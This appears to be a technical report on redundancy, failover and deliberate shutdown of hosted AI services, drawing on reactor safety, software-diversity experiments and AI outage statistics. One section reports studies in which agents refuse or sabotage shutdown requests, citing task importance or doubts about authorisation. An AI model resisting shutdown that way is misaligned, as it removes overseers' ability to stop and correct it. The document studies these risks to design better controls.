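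Each system must be able to stop the reactor alone, even when partly broken. Koclas, of the École Polytechnique in Montreal, writes that safety analysts assume the two most effective of the rod system's 28 rods stay out of the core. For the injection system, they assume that the most effective of its six lines does not work. According to the Canadian Nuclear FAQ, each system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and uses two-out-of-three voting. *CANDU Safety* (2001) adds that separate teams program the two systems' logic in different languages, which makes it less likely that both contain the same bug.

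The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says in its design rules that the two means of shutdown should share no components and together fail less than once in 100,000 demands. It recognises that they may not be completely independent. Two systems that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if they were independent, so a target of one in 100,000 would leave some room for failures with a common cause.

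The rules also require shutdown to use stored energy, such as that of a raised rod, because the normal power supply may be what has failed. An AI operator can get a similar effect from permission that expires. For example, each substrate could need a licence to run that expires after an hour unless a central service renews it. If a stop command doesn't get through, the operator stops renewing the licence and the substrate shuts down within an hour.

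*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes proposals to build expiring licences into chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of hardware mechanisms as low and of data-centre controls as high. Expiring licences reduce availability wherever they are enforced. If they last an hour, every substrate stops when the renewal service is down for longer than that. A licence that lasts a day would survive most such outages, but a substrate that missed the stop command could then keep running for up to a day.

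Once an automatic reactor shutdown begins, operators must not be able to stop it, and the reactor stays off until someone deliberately restarts it. In cloud software, by contrast, the control plane usually starts a replacement when a machine stops, and the load balancer sends traffic to any site that still responds. These functions are built to keep a service running through failures, but they will also counteract a deliberate shutdown unless operators turn them off first.

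### Safe when off, or not

A reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops, because the fuel continues to give off heat. Canadian plants therefore keep standby generators, emergency generators and batteries. The chain reaction is fail-safe because its safe state is off, but the cooling has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep working through a fault.

Confusing the two can kill people. In July 2013 an oil train was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running engine. Perez recounts that firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

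Whether a hosted AI system is safe when off depends on whether its users can go without an answer for longer than their fallbacks take to start. If a clinic can wait an hour for a summary of a patient's notes, and a doctor can read the notes in ten minutes, the model is safe when off. If a warehouse robot needs an instruction every second and its fallback is a technician twenty minutes away, the model is not safe when off unless the robot can stop itself. The same copy of the model may serve both the clinic and the warehouse, and its operator may not know what either uses it for.

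The part that must keep working is therefore safer outside the hosted system, just as reactor designers give cooling its own pumps and power. Perez proposes that any equipment an agent controls have a marked manual stop that anyone present can use without a password. Adding substrates is a poor alternative, because even a successful failover can take minutes.

### An orderly stop

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on.

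An orderly stop of an AI system resembles category 1, but it has to reach more places. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Halting the agent at any one of them leaves problems unresolved. If the model stops, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the program's server stops, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs, and it can't recall a payment.

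No standard procedure covers all of this, but a reasonable sequence, carried out on all substrates together, would be:

1. Refuse new work. Operators turn off automatic failover and replacement, then make the gateways on every route reject requests, with a message that tells client programs not to retry.
2. Let short requests finish. Most answers take seconds, so a limit of a minute or two is enough.
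3. Bring agent tasks to a safe state. Each agent completes or cancels the outside action it is in the middle of, starts no other, and cancels anything it has scheduled for later. In the invoice example, the payment either goes through and into the log, or doesn't go out.
4. Save records. Logs, edited files and a list of unfinished tasks go to storage that the agents can't alter.
5. Revoke credentials. This comes after the third step because agents need their keys to complete or cancel an action.
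6. Remove capacity. Operators set the target number of engines to zero, stop the ones still running and release the machines.
7. Confirm the stop on every substrate, using evidence that doesn't come from the stopped software, such as network traffic or power draw.

The third step is the hardest to guarantee. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests it by inserting a shutdown request into recorded agent tasks. Some agents don't comply, and their stated reasons include the task's importance and doubts that the request is authorised. Perez also cites Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. Those tests were contrived. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent, which is still far too high for a step the others depend on.

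But a model can't act alone. It writes a request to send an email or move money, and an ordinary program carries it out. Operators can make that program refuse further actions whatever the model writes. The program should also check who is giving the order to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

Confirmation fails in a less obvious way, because a silent site may still be running with a broken link. If the site runs on an expiring licence, the operator can wait until the licence runs out. Another approach is to treat silence as a reason to stop. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who heard a warning detonator on the track and then saw no signal had to act as if the signal were at danger. A substrate that stops whenever it loses contact follows the same rule, but it also has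 an outage each time the link fails.

### When speed matters more

One objection to an orderly stop is that it gives a dangerous system extra minutes. Perez notes that a command arriving seconds late may come after the harm is done, as when an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

The objection is right if the agents can't be trusted to wind down. Suppose 10,000 agents each take one outside action every ten minutes, and each action lasts six seconds. An instant stop interrupts about 100 actions partway through. A five-minute orderly stop interrupts none if the agents cooperate, but if they ignore it and nothing else blocks them, they can take 5,000 more actions. In a routine stop, such as one before maintenance, there is no need to leave 100 actions unfinished, but when the agents themselves are the danger, doing so is much better than allowing 5,000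 more.

In an emergency, an operator can first revoke credentials, which blocks most new outside actions. It can then freeze the engines with the power still on, as in a category 2 stop, so that the logs survive. Next it saves the records, removes capacity and confirms the stop. People have to sort out the half-finished actions afterwards, which is much easier if the agents' programs log each action before attempting it and attach a unique number to each payment. Perez also suggests a legal delay before some actions become final, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. With such a delay, a fast stop can prevent some of the harm even if it comes slightly too late.

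## Experiments on independence and failover

People have tried to measure β, the share of failures with a common cause, and how often failover works, because neither can be derived from theory. Most of these attempts were on systems much smaller than an AI company's.

### Separately written programs

An operator can run different software at each site, assuming that separate teams make mistakes independently. Canada's reactors rely partly on this idea for their two shutdown systems. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, California, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program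 had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

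The pairs differed widely in how often they failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never at the same time as any Virginia program. So β ranged from zero to one depending on the pair, and an average would have been badly wrong for pairs at either extreme.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead programmers working independently to make mistakes in the same places.

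Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, the development process was casual and the testing was inadequate. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued that the critics had counted identical faults, when they should have counted failures on the same input, which are what matter to a voting system. Their best evidence is a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently and had one of the critics on its team.

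The reply also shows that diversity helped. When three programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.07 to 0.004 per cent, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen by a factor of roughly 600.

Both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one they studied. But their result is still a reason not to assume that programs fail independently just because different teams wrote them. Anthropic's versions of its serving software for three makes of chip probably have even more in common than the students' programs, since one company writes them all to do the same job.

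### Auditing for shared parts

An operator can look for the parts that would cause joint failures before any occur. Ford's proposal to map dependencies in a graph led to a working tool, which Zhai, Chen, Ford and colleagues (2014) presented in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. Zhai describes the tool in more detail in a later thesis.

For each server, the tool monitors network traffic to find the routers and switches on each route, reads the hardware's model numbers, and looks up which software packages each program needs. It combines this information into a graph and searches for risk groups, which are sets of components that would stop the service if they all failed. If a service runs on two servers that share no components, every risk group has at least two members, so a risk group with one member is a shared component whose failure can stop both servers.

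Zhai tried the tool on three small cases. The first used the network plan of a real data centre to examine 190 ways to place a service on two racks. Only 27 (14 per cent) had no unexpected risk group. In the second, a lab cloud ran two copies of a database on two virtual machines. The audit found that both were on the same physical server, which a diagram of the service would not have shown. The cloud's placement software had chosen the least busy server each time.

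The third case compared the software packages behind four storage products, treating each product as a different cloud company's. MongoDB and CouchDB had 14 per cent of their combined packages in common, while Riak and MongoDB had 51 per cent. Cloud companies are unlikely to publish such lists, so the tool lets them compare encrypted ones. Each company encrypts every list in turn, using a method that gives the same result whichever company goes first, so matching entries look identical and the companies can count them without reading them.

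The computing time required is modest. The private comparison took about 200 seconds for each of three companies with 100,000 components each. An exact search for risk groups in a simulated network of 4,176 devices took more than 17 hours, but random sampling found 92 per cent of the groups in 90 minutes.

Getting complete data is harder. Zhai found no systematic way to collect power dependencies, and a company could leave embarrassing items off its list. The audit also goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that a check before launch can't find faults that later updates introduce, and proposes a new check at each important update.

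Another weakness of the private comparison is that it counts every component equally. Two AI hosts that share only one of their 10,000 components, a login service, would get an almost perfect score, even though a failure of that service would stop both.

### Emptying a data centre on purpose

Facebook has looked for hidden dependencies by moving live traffic. In *Maelstrom*, Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues (2018) describe the software their team at Facebook built for this. For each service, the software stores the steps for moving work elsewhere and their required order. Several times a week, Facebook uses it to drain a working data centre as if the site were failing. The times below are for one service of each type.

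| Type of traffic | How Facebook moves it | Time | Closest match in an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests | Sends them to other sites | 10 minutes | Single questions |
| Messaging sessions | Redirects new sessions, then cuts the old ones so that they reconnect | About an hour | Conversations with a KV cache on one machine |
| Copies of stored data | Stops updating the copies at the site | 3 minutes | Backup logs |
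| Main copies of stored data | Makes a copy at another site the main one | 18 minutes | Account records and agent logs |

Facebook's first drills covered only web servers, which are the easiest to move, and still took more than ten hours because engineers kept finding dependencies they hadn't known about. By 2018 Facebook could move all user traffic out of a data centre in 40 minutes and all internal traffic in 110.

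Returning traffic to a site can be harder than moving it away. In one drill, Facebook returned web traffic to a site before restoring a back-end service that the traffic needed. Errors continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service, and Facebook added the dependency to its plan only afterward. After a real network failure, a storage system catching up at more than ten times its normal rate took bandwidth that other services needed. Veeraraghavan and colleagues say that drills revealed dependencies more reliably than logs and traces did.

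The practice helped when a configuration change crashed every copy of a search component in one data centre. Alerts took two minutes and the drain took seven, so users were back on working servers before anyone found the cause, which took twenty minutes.

A drain is less severe than a disaster, since the site still works and traffic leaves in steps. Every quarter Facebook runs a harsher test that cuts a data centre off from the network, which Veeraraghavan and colleagues compare with annual exercises at Google and Amazon. Netflix's Chaos Monkey works on a smaller scale, switching off individual machines. Facebook's drills can't show what happens when a whole provider fails, because Facebook runs all the sites. Draining can also spread a failure. If a malformed request is crashing the servers, moving the traffic will crash servers at the next site too, so Facebook moves a small share first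 and watches the effect.

Failover requires spare capacity. Meta (2023) recalls that it had three major data centres when its disaster programme began and wasn't prepared to lose one. It added capacity so that the remaining regions could absorb the load if one was lost.

Draining also rehearses part of a deliberate shutdown, because it takes one site's traffic to zero in a known order. The hour or two it takes would be far too slow in an emergency, but much of that time is spent protecting the sites that receive the traffic, which a full shutdown wouldn't need to do. The drills don't test whether Facebook could stop every site at once.

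### Restarting a language model

When an inference engine fails, it loses its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for every conversation it was handling. Whether to save this cache depends on its size. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and for each token every layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is about 330 kilobytes per token. In a model of this design, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up 33 gigabytes, while the text takes up less than half a megabyte. Sending the cache over a ten-gigabit link would take 26 seconds.

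The cache grows with every token, unlike the weights. A thousand conversations, each running at 50 tokens a second, would produce 16 gigabytes of new cache each second, more than a hundred-gigabit link can carry. It therefore makes more sense to send the text to a distant site and recompute the cache there. Copying the cache becomes practical inside one building, where links are faster.

Cao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LUMEN*, first simulated a system without such copies. Four workers, each holding a full copy of Llama-3-70B, share the traffic, and one fails. Until it has reloaded, the average wait for the first token is 4.69 seconds, up from 1.16. Requests that were on the failed worker wait about 26 seconds, including the time they had already spent, but they make up only 2.7 per cent of requests in that period. The other requests wait longer because the three remaining workers have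 to handle all the traffic.

The prototype copies each request's cache to the ordinary memory of another worker, chosen by how busy it is. While the failed worker reloads, it runs a small model that drafts text for a busy worker to check. With four workers and a model of 32 billion parameters, this halved recovery time compared with a plain restart. It used up to 160 gigabytes of memory per worker. *GhostServe* (2026) warns that full copies of the cache can exhaust a server's memory and make the system less reliable.

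In *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) question whether saving interrupted requests should be the priority. They argue that these requests are usually quick to redo, and that the main loss is the engine's capacity while it restarts. Cao and colleagues' simulation supports this on average, since requests that never touched the failed worker account for about four-fifths of the total increase in waiting time. Saving the cache would matter more for agents with very long histories, because these take the longest to recompute.

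The Nvidia team also has the best data on how often engines fail. Over 18 weeks, a cluster of 918 GPUs running about 150 copies of various models had 5,762 restarts, or roughly one per copy every three days. In at least 77 per cent of them, the software had crashed and the chips were fine. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) reports recovery times of up to ten minutes for LLM serving in general.

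The team's solution keeps a second engine ready on the same chips, sharing one copy of the weights with the first. When the first crashes, the second takes over in under seven seconds, 13 to 29 times faster than an ordinary restart. It uses 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory per chip, regardless of the model's size. The team estimates that this would have saved 79 per cent of the 2,967 GPU-hours the cluster lost to recovery.

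A spare engine on the same chips isn't a second substrate, and both engines fail if the server loses power. But if most failures are like those in Nvidia's cluster, a spare engine is a far cheaper way to deal with them than another data centre. If a chip fails, the Nvidia system loads a saved image of the engine onto a healthy chip, which is 2.1 to 5.4 times faster than a restart.

*FailSafe* (2025) reports a larger gain, with recovery 183 times faster than standard methods. It backs up the cache and reloads only the weights it needs, so a model split across several GPUs can keep running when some of them fail. Like the Nvidia and LUMEN prototypes, it handles the loss of chips or engines, not of a region.

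*SkyServe* (2024) spreads a model across regions and clouds. It rents spot machines, which are cheaper because the cloud company can take them back at short notice, and treats their loss as routine. In its tests, clouds took back spot GPUs more often than spot CPUs. Using several clouds helps because they may not all run short of GPUs at the same time, but it doesn't protect against a bad model release, which would stop every copy.

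Taken further, the same approach would split a model across many small machines, perhaps in volunteers' homes. Suppose ten machines each hold a tenth of the layers and a message takes 30 milliseconds to get from one to the next. Each token has to pass through all ten, so a user gets at most about three tokens a second, even if the computation takes no time. If each machine is online 95 per cent of the time and they drop out independently, all ten are online together only 60 per cent of the time. With three volunteers holding each tenth, at least one copy of every tenth would be online 99.9 per cent of the time, but answers would be no faster. Stopping all three holders of any one tenth would stop the network, provided nobody else has those weights.

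### Gateways that switch between providers

A business can also leave failover to a gateway, a program that passes each request to one of several AI companies and tries another if the first fails. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), from the company Metriqual, describes five faults in gateways. Pandey and Singh found two in their own load tests and took the other three from public bug reports about LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway.

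Two of the faults are silent, meaning the gateway returns a success code with the wrong content. One appeared in a test of whether a conversation keeps its context when it moves to a backup model. Almost all conversations survived the switch when five ran at a time, but only about 28 per cent did when a hundred ran at a time. The test program kept all the histories in one shared store, where simultaneous requests overwrote each other, so the backup model received pieces of other people's conversations. Uptime monitors would have shown no problem, and in a real product the fault would also be a privacy breach.

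The other silent fault was in the LiteLLM gateway. When a model made two tool calls at once, for example to open two files, the gateway gave both calls the same number, so the user's program joined them into one unreadable instruction. The error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network problem.

The other three faults cause visible errors, and an outage at the provider sets off two of them. In the first, a hundred agents lost their connection at once and all retried at the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault was brief. The remedy is to wait longer after each attempt and add a random delay. In the second, the gateway counted each customer's requests in progress but did not subtract those that failed. After enough failures, it refused all new requests from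 that customer, even though none were running. In the third, a health check froze the whole gateway while waiting for a database.

Five cases are too few to show how common such faults are. Pandey and Singh argue that silent ones are the most dangerous, which is plausible but rests on two examples. Their load tests used a simulated provider. Still, requests to every provider pass through the gateway, and two of these faults appear just when a customer needs the backup. A business that tests its gateway with one request at a time, while every provider is working, would miss most of these faults.

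### When the backup is a different model

If the backup is a different model, failover changes the service even when the gateway works perfectly. The change is smaller if the two models make the same mistakes, but shared mistakes also make each model less useful for checking the other.

Suppose models A and B each misread 5 per cent of invoices. If they misread the same ones, switching from A to B during an outage doesn't change which invoices are misread, and the business's existing checks for A's weak spots still work. If their errors are independent, B misreads 4.75 per cent of all invoices that A would have read correctly, and staff won't know where to look for those errors. Similar errors are therefore convenient for failover, but they are a serious problem for a business that runs both models all the time and flags any disagreement, because the two can agree on a wrong answer.

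Knight and Leveson's result suggests some overlap in failures, since hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. Models that learn from much of the same public text may overlap more. The question has become more practical now that AI makes programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification.

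A business can run a small version of the 1986 experiment on its own work by giving both models 2,000 invoices with known answers and counting how many both get wrong. If each model gets 5 per cent wrong and their errors are independent, they would both fail on about five invoices. If they both fail on 50, half of each model's errors are shared. The second model would then be a weak check on the first, but if the business switched to it during an outage, only half of its errors would be unfamiliar.

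## What large collections of AI service incidents show

Records of real incidents can help estimate how often a second substrate would have kept an AI service running, a question small experiments can't settle. Three studies have gathered such records on a large scale. One uses the status pages where companies publish their own outages, and two use Microsoft's internal files. None addresses this question directly, but their figures on timing, causes and repairs put limits on the answer.

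### Outages that the companies published

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to 31 August 2024. (Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional and famous characters.) The collection has 542 incident reports, the oldest from February 2021, and covers eight services, including the APIs that let other programs use the models.

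| Service | Median time to resolve | Median time between failures | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 2.04 days | 99.66 per cent |
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 1.99 days | 99.82 per cent |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 1.74 days | 99.84 per cent |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.09 days | 99.92 per cent |
| Character.AI | 1.00 hours | 3.94 days | 99.59 per cent |

Average resolution times are much longer than the medians because about 6 to 8 per cent of each company's incidents lasted more than a day. On average, ChatGPT had a new incident every four days and took 3.6 hours to resolve it. If incidents didn't overlap, ChatGPT had one open nearly 4 per cent of the time, yet it lost only 0.34 per cent of its availability. Many incidents don't count as outages, and an incident stays open while engineers check that their fix keeps working. For ChatGPT, that check took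 about two-thirds of the total time.

The availability formula also shrinks the figure. A partial outage, which only a small fraction of users notice, counts for 30 per cent of its length. If a day has M minutes of major outage and P minutes of partial outage, its availability is

A = 1 − (M + 0.3P) / 1,440

Claude had almost no major outages in this period, so its 3,017 outage minutes count as only 983. Counting every minute in full would triple its downtime and lower its availability from 99.84 to 99.5 per cent.

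The reports also show that finding the cause of an outage can take much longer than fixing it. On 10 April 2024, OpenAI's engineers spent 2 hours and 43 minutes finding the cause of a ChatGPT outage and 10 minutes fixing it. An operator with a second substrate could move traffic there before finding the cause, as Facebook did, provided the same fault doesn't then occur there.

### Services that failed together

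Two services from the same company make poor backups for each other. On 24 of the 29 days when Claude had an outage, the Anthropic API had one too. OpenAI's services were more isolated from each other, and its API had an outage on about half of ChatGPT's outage days. About 72 per cent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study, while 8 per cent of OpenAI's affected all four of its services.

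Chu and colleagues suggest that the companies' different clouds may explain the gap, but a shared login service would explain Anthropic's pattern equally well. On 28 April 2026, users of six Anthropic products had access and authentication errors for 78 minutes (Anthropic, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, 2026). OpenAI's advantage may also have shrunk since the company merged ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex into one platform in May 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported an outage on 25 July that hit all three.

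Chu and colleagues see no correlation between failures at different companies, and they recommend using one company's service as a backup for another's. In their own data, however, ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of all days. If the failures were independent, there would have been about three such days, or four if all of ChatGPT's outages fell within the shorter period that Claude's records cover.

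That excess doesn't prove that the two services share a component. Both companies' incidents cluster on weekdays between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, so their outages would tend to fall on the same days even without one. Two outages on the same day also may not overlap, since the average one lasted 74 minutes for ChatGPT and 101 for Claude. A customer with both services would therefore have had a working one on at least three-quarters of Claude's outage days. But *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026.

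Members of the same Amsterdam group have since automated the collection. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open tool that collects incident reports from the status pages of four companies, runs 17 kinds of analysis on 11 services, and uses a language model to explain the charts. By 10 January 2025 it had collected 792 reports. Anthropic's total had grown from 141 to 225 in just over four months, and its incidents still usually affected all three of its services. But the tool can only collect what companies publish, and they seldom publish causes. Only 6 per cent of the reports that Chu and colleagues studied included a postmortem.

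### Causes in Microsoft's internal records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. Its general statistics cover hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which rents out OpenAI's models. Microsoft's engineers record a cause for most serious incidents, and the researchers labelled the causes of a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. Microsoft keeps the absolute numbers secret, so the study gives only shares and relative times.

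Generative AI incidents took 1.12 time units to mitigate on average, compared with 0.65 for Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than monitoring software, detected 38.3 per cent of them, compared with 13.7 per cent for the other services. The monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0 per cent against 3.8). Part of the reason is that 46 per cent of the AI services were still in development or preview. These detection problems matter for failover, because software can't move traffic away from a fault it hasn't detected, and a false alarm can move traffic unnecessarily.

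Infrastructure was the leading cause of severe incidents, at 27.2 per cent. Most of these incidents were hardware failures, such as worn-out GPUs, and the rest were network and storage problems. Configuration followed at 24.5 per cent, then code bugs at 21.5, incorrect use by customers at 14.1 and operator errors at 12.7.

Ranganathan and colleagues rank the causes of their 156 incidents from April to June 2025 differently. They attribute about 60 per cent to the inference engine and only about 20 per cent to infrastructure. Faulty model settings account for 16 per cent, and operational failures such as bad alerts account for the remaining 4 per cent.

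Most of this disagreement is probably about labels. Ranganathan and colleagues treat a timeout as a cause and assign it to the engine. Chen and colleagues, who have no engine category, treat slow or failing responses as a symptom and ask whether hardware, a setting or a bug caused them. The infrastructure categories also differ. Ranganathan and colleagues include misconfigured deployment templates, which Chen and colleagues would presumably call a configuration problem. Without them, infrastructure falls to 15 per cent of the 156 incidents. If engines that ran out of resources count as infrastructure instead, the share rises to 37 per cent. Chen and colleagues' figure of 27 per cent lies between the two.

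The studies also cover different work. Chen and colleagues include services that let customers train and deploy their own versions of a model, and failed deployments made up 36 per cent of the severe incidents they studied. The later study covers only a system that answers requests, when its traffic was growing by about a quarter in three months, so overloaded engines were to be expected. Because the two studies differ in labels, services and periods, comparing them can't show whether hardware became more reliable.

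### Which incidents another substrate would prevent

The table sorts the causes in both studies by whether one more site would have helped Microsoft. This hypothetical site has its own machines, network, storage and spare capacity but runs the same software releases, and failover to it always works. Neither study sorts its incidents this way, so the classes and totals are inferred from their published categories.

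| Effect of another substrate | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the incident | 27 per cent: hardware, network, storage | 11 per cent: bad machines, broken links between them, storage, late delivery of computing power |
| Receives a copy of the fault | 36 per cent: code bugs, customers' incorrect use | 28 per cent: model settings, deployment templates, cache and memory bugs, missing or faulty alerts |
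| Unclear | 37 per cent: configuration, operators' errors | 62 per cent: timeouts, overload, crashes, slow responses, network software, rollouts |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

A second substrate would clearly have prevented between a tenth and a quarter of these incidents. Counting every unclear case as prevented would raise the share to between 64 and 72 per cent.

In the unclear cases, whether a second site would help depends on details that the incident categories leave out. In one incident that Chen and colleagues describe, engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance. A second site would have helped unless it had received the same setting. It would also help with a crash caused by a random event at the first site, but might not if the cause was a malformed request, which would move with the traffic. A second site with idle accelerators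 would relieve an overload, but so would the same accelerators at the first site.

An operator can avoid some copied faults by releasing software to one site at a time. Engineers ended 15.2 per cent of the severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' study by undoing a recent change. In many of those cases, a site still running the previous version could have taken the traffic, so staggered releases might roughly match the benefit of duplicate hardware at much lower cost. However, the operator has to wait long enough between sites for a fault to appear, and people still notice more than a third of faults before the monitors detect them.

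These are shares of incidents, and a second substrate would probably save a smaller share of the lost hours. In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied took more than 49 hours to mitigate. Repairs to code or settings took longest, and the faults that need them are often present at every site.

Microsoft seldom ended an incident by sending traffic elsewhere. This was the main remedy in 2.7 per cent of the severe incidents Chen and colleagues studied and in 7 of the 156 later ones. Failover may still be useful despite these low figures. In 75 of the 156 incidents, engineers only monitored the problem, because the fault was temporary or the system repaired itself. Nearly all of the 156 stayed within a single endpoint, so another endpoint with the same model and enough free capacity could in principle have taken over.

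A successful automatic failover may also leave no severe incident to study. Microsoft runs its services in many regions, so its files mostly contain failures that this redundancy did not handle. The sorting therefore estimates what one more site would add for a company that already has several. A company with a single site would gain more from its first backup, since it has no protection against even a routine power failure.

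A backup from another company, with a different model and different software, would also avoid most of the copied faults. It wouldn't help with customers' own mistakes, which caused 14 per cent of the severe incidents Chen and colleagues studied. The different model would give different answers, but this kind of backup protects a customer against far more causes of failure than another site with the same software.

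### Uptime in late 2026

In late November 2026 OpenAI's status page showed 99.26 per cent uptime for ChatGPT, 99.97 per cent for the APIs and 99.94 per cent for Codex. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives Anthropic's figures for 4 September as 99.4 per cent for the claude.ai website and 99.5 per cent for the API. Both companies measure uptime over a rolling 90 days, so ChatGPT's figure corresponds to about 16 hours of downtime and claude.ai's to about 13.

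Claude's figures improved over the summer. Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82 per cent for claude.ai on 10 June and 99.36 per cent on 26 August. ChatGPT's figures fell from 99.91 per cent in the winter, according to OpenAI (2026), to 99.64 per cent in early September and then to 99.26 per cent.

The November figure appears to count ChatGPT as down whenever at least one of its 16 components was down. The figure is lower than the uptime of any single component, and its loss of 0.74 per cent is close to the sum of the components' losses, 0.80 per cent. The least reliable component, the agent, had 99.55 per cent uptime. Ordinary conversations had 99.95 per cent, a loss of about an hour in 90 days. The winter figure covered 12 components, and under this kind of count each new feature can lower the total even if the old ones work as well as before. The decline therefore doesn't mean that conversations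 with ChatGPT failed eight times as often.

Other faults barely affect published uptime figures. On 3 September OpenAI logged nearly two hours of elevated errors affecting four Codex components, yet the next day its status page still showed 100 per cent uptime for Codex. Elevated errors, in which some requests fail and others succeed, apparently didn't count as downtime.

The number of hours with an open incident errs in the opposite direction. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), an outside tally of the same status page, counts 43 incidents in October 2026. At least one incident was open during 226 of the month's 744 hours, but many were minor, such as billing errors. For claude.ai, Pingoru (2026) counts 44 incidents in July but only 9 in September, which fits the improvement in Anthropic's own figures.

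Anthropic's November log also lists long faults that no extra computing site would have prevented. According to Anthropic (2026), signing in with an Apple account failed for some users of the iPhone app for 66 hours, and a fault at Microsoft disrupted Claude's access to email and calendars for more than 24 hours, but neither fault stopped the models from answering.

### What the records miss

Companies write their own incident records, often late. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which collects user complaints, lists a 24-minute ChatGPT outage in August 2026 that OpenAI acknowledged 39 minutes after the complaints began. A customer whose failover is triggered by the official status page would have switched after the service had recovered.

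User complaints provide an outside check, and they cover Gemini, which Chu and colleagues left out. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of 3.72 million US problem reports from January 2025 to April 2026. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 such days, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two. Claude also did worse than ChatGPT on the status pages in the first half of the year. But Ookla's method overcounts such days for a fast-growing service, because the median includes months when the service had far fewer users.

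Outside checks can't reveal what causes incidents. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,087 public reports from Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but extracts root causes only from Microsoft's 127. Evidence on the causes of AI incidents therefore comes mainly from one company, whose two studies can't be checked against raw data.

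An average across all users doesn't show which users lost service. Suppose a model that receives 5 per cent of a company's requests fails completely for a day. Its users lose 24 hours of service, but the status page records 7.2 hours of downtime if the company classes the fault as a partial outage, and a calculation based on the share of failed requests gives 1.2 hours. OpenAI warns that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a business that depends on one model should take its own measurements of that model's availability.

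Uptime figures leave out almost all wrong answers. In 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, the service returned a bad result without an error. Some models gave poor answers to simple questions, and content filters blocked harmless requests or let harmful text through. In one kind of case, faulty GPUs produced gibberish. A second substrate could replace those GPUs, but a load balancer that only checks whether machines respond would keep sending work to the faulty ones. To trigger failover for such faults, an operator also has to test the answers, for example by regularly sending every site questions with known answers.

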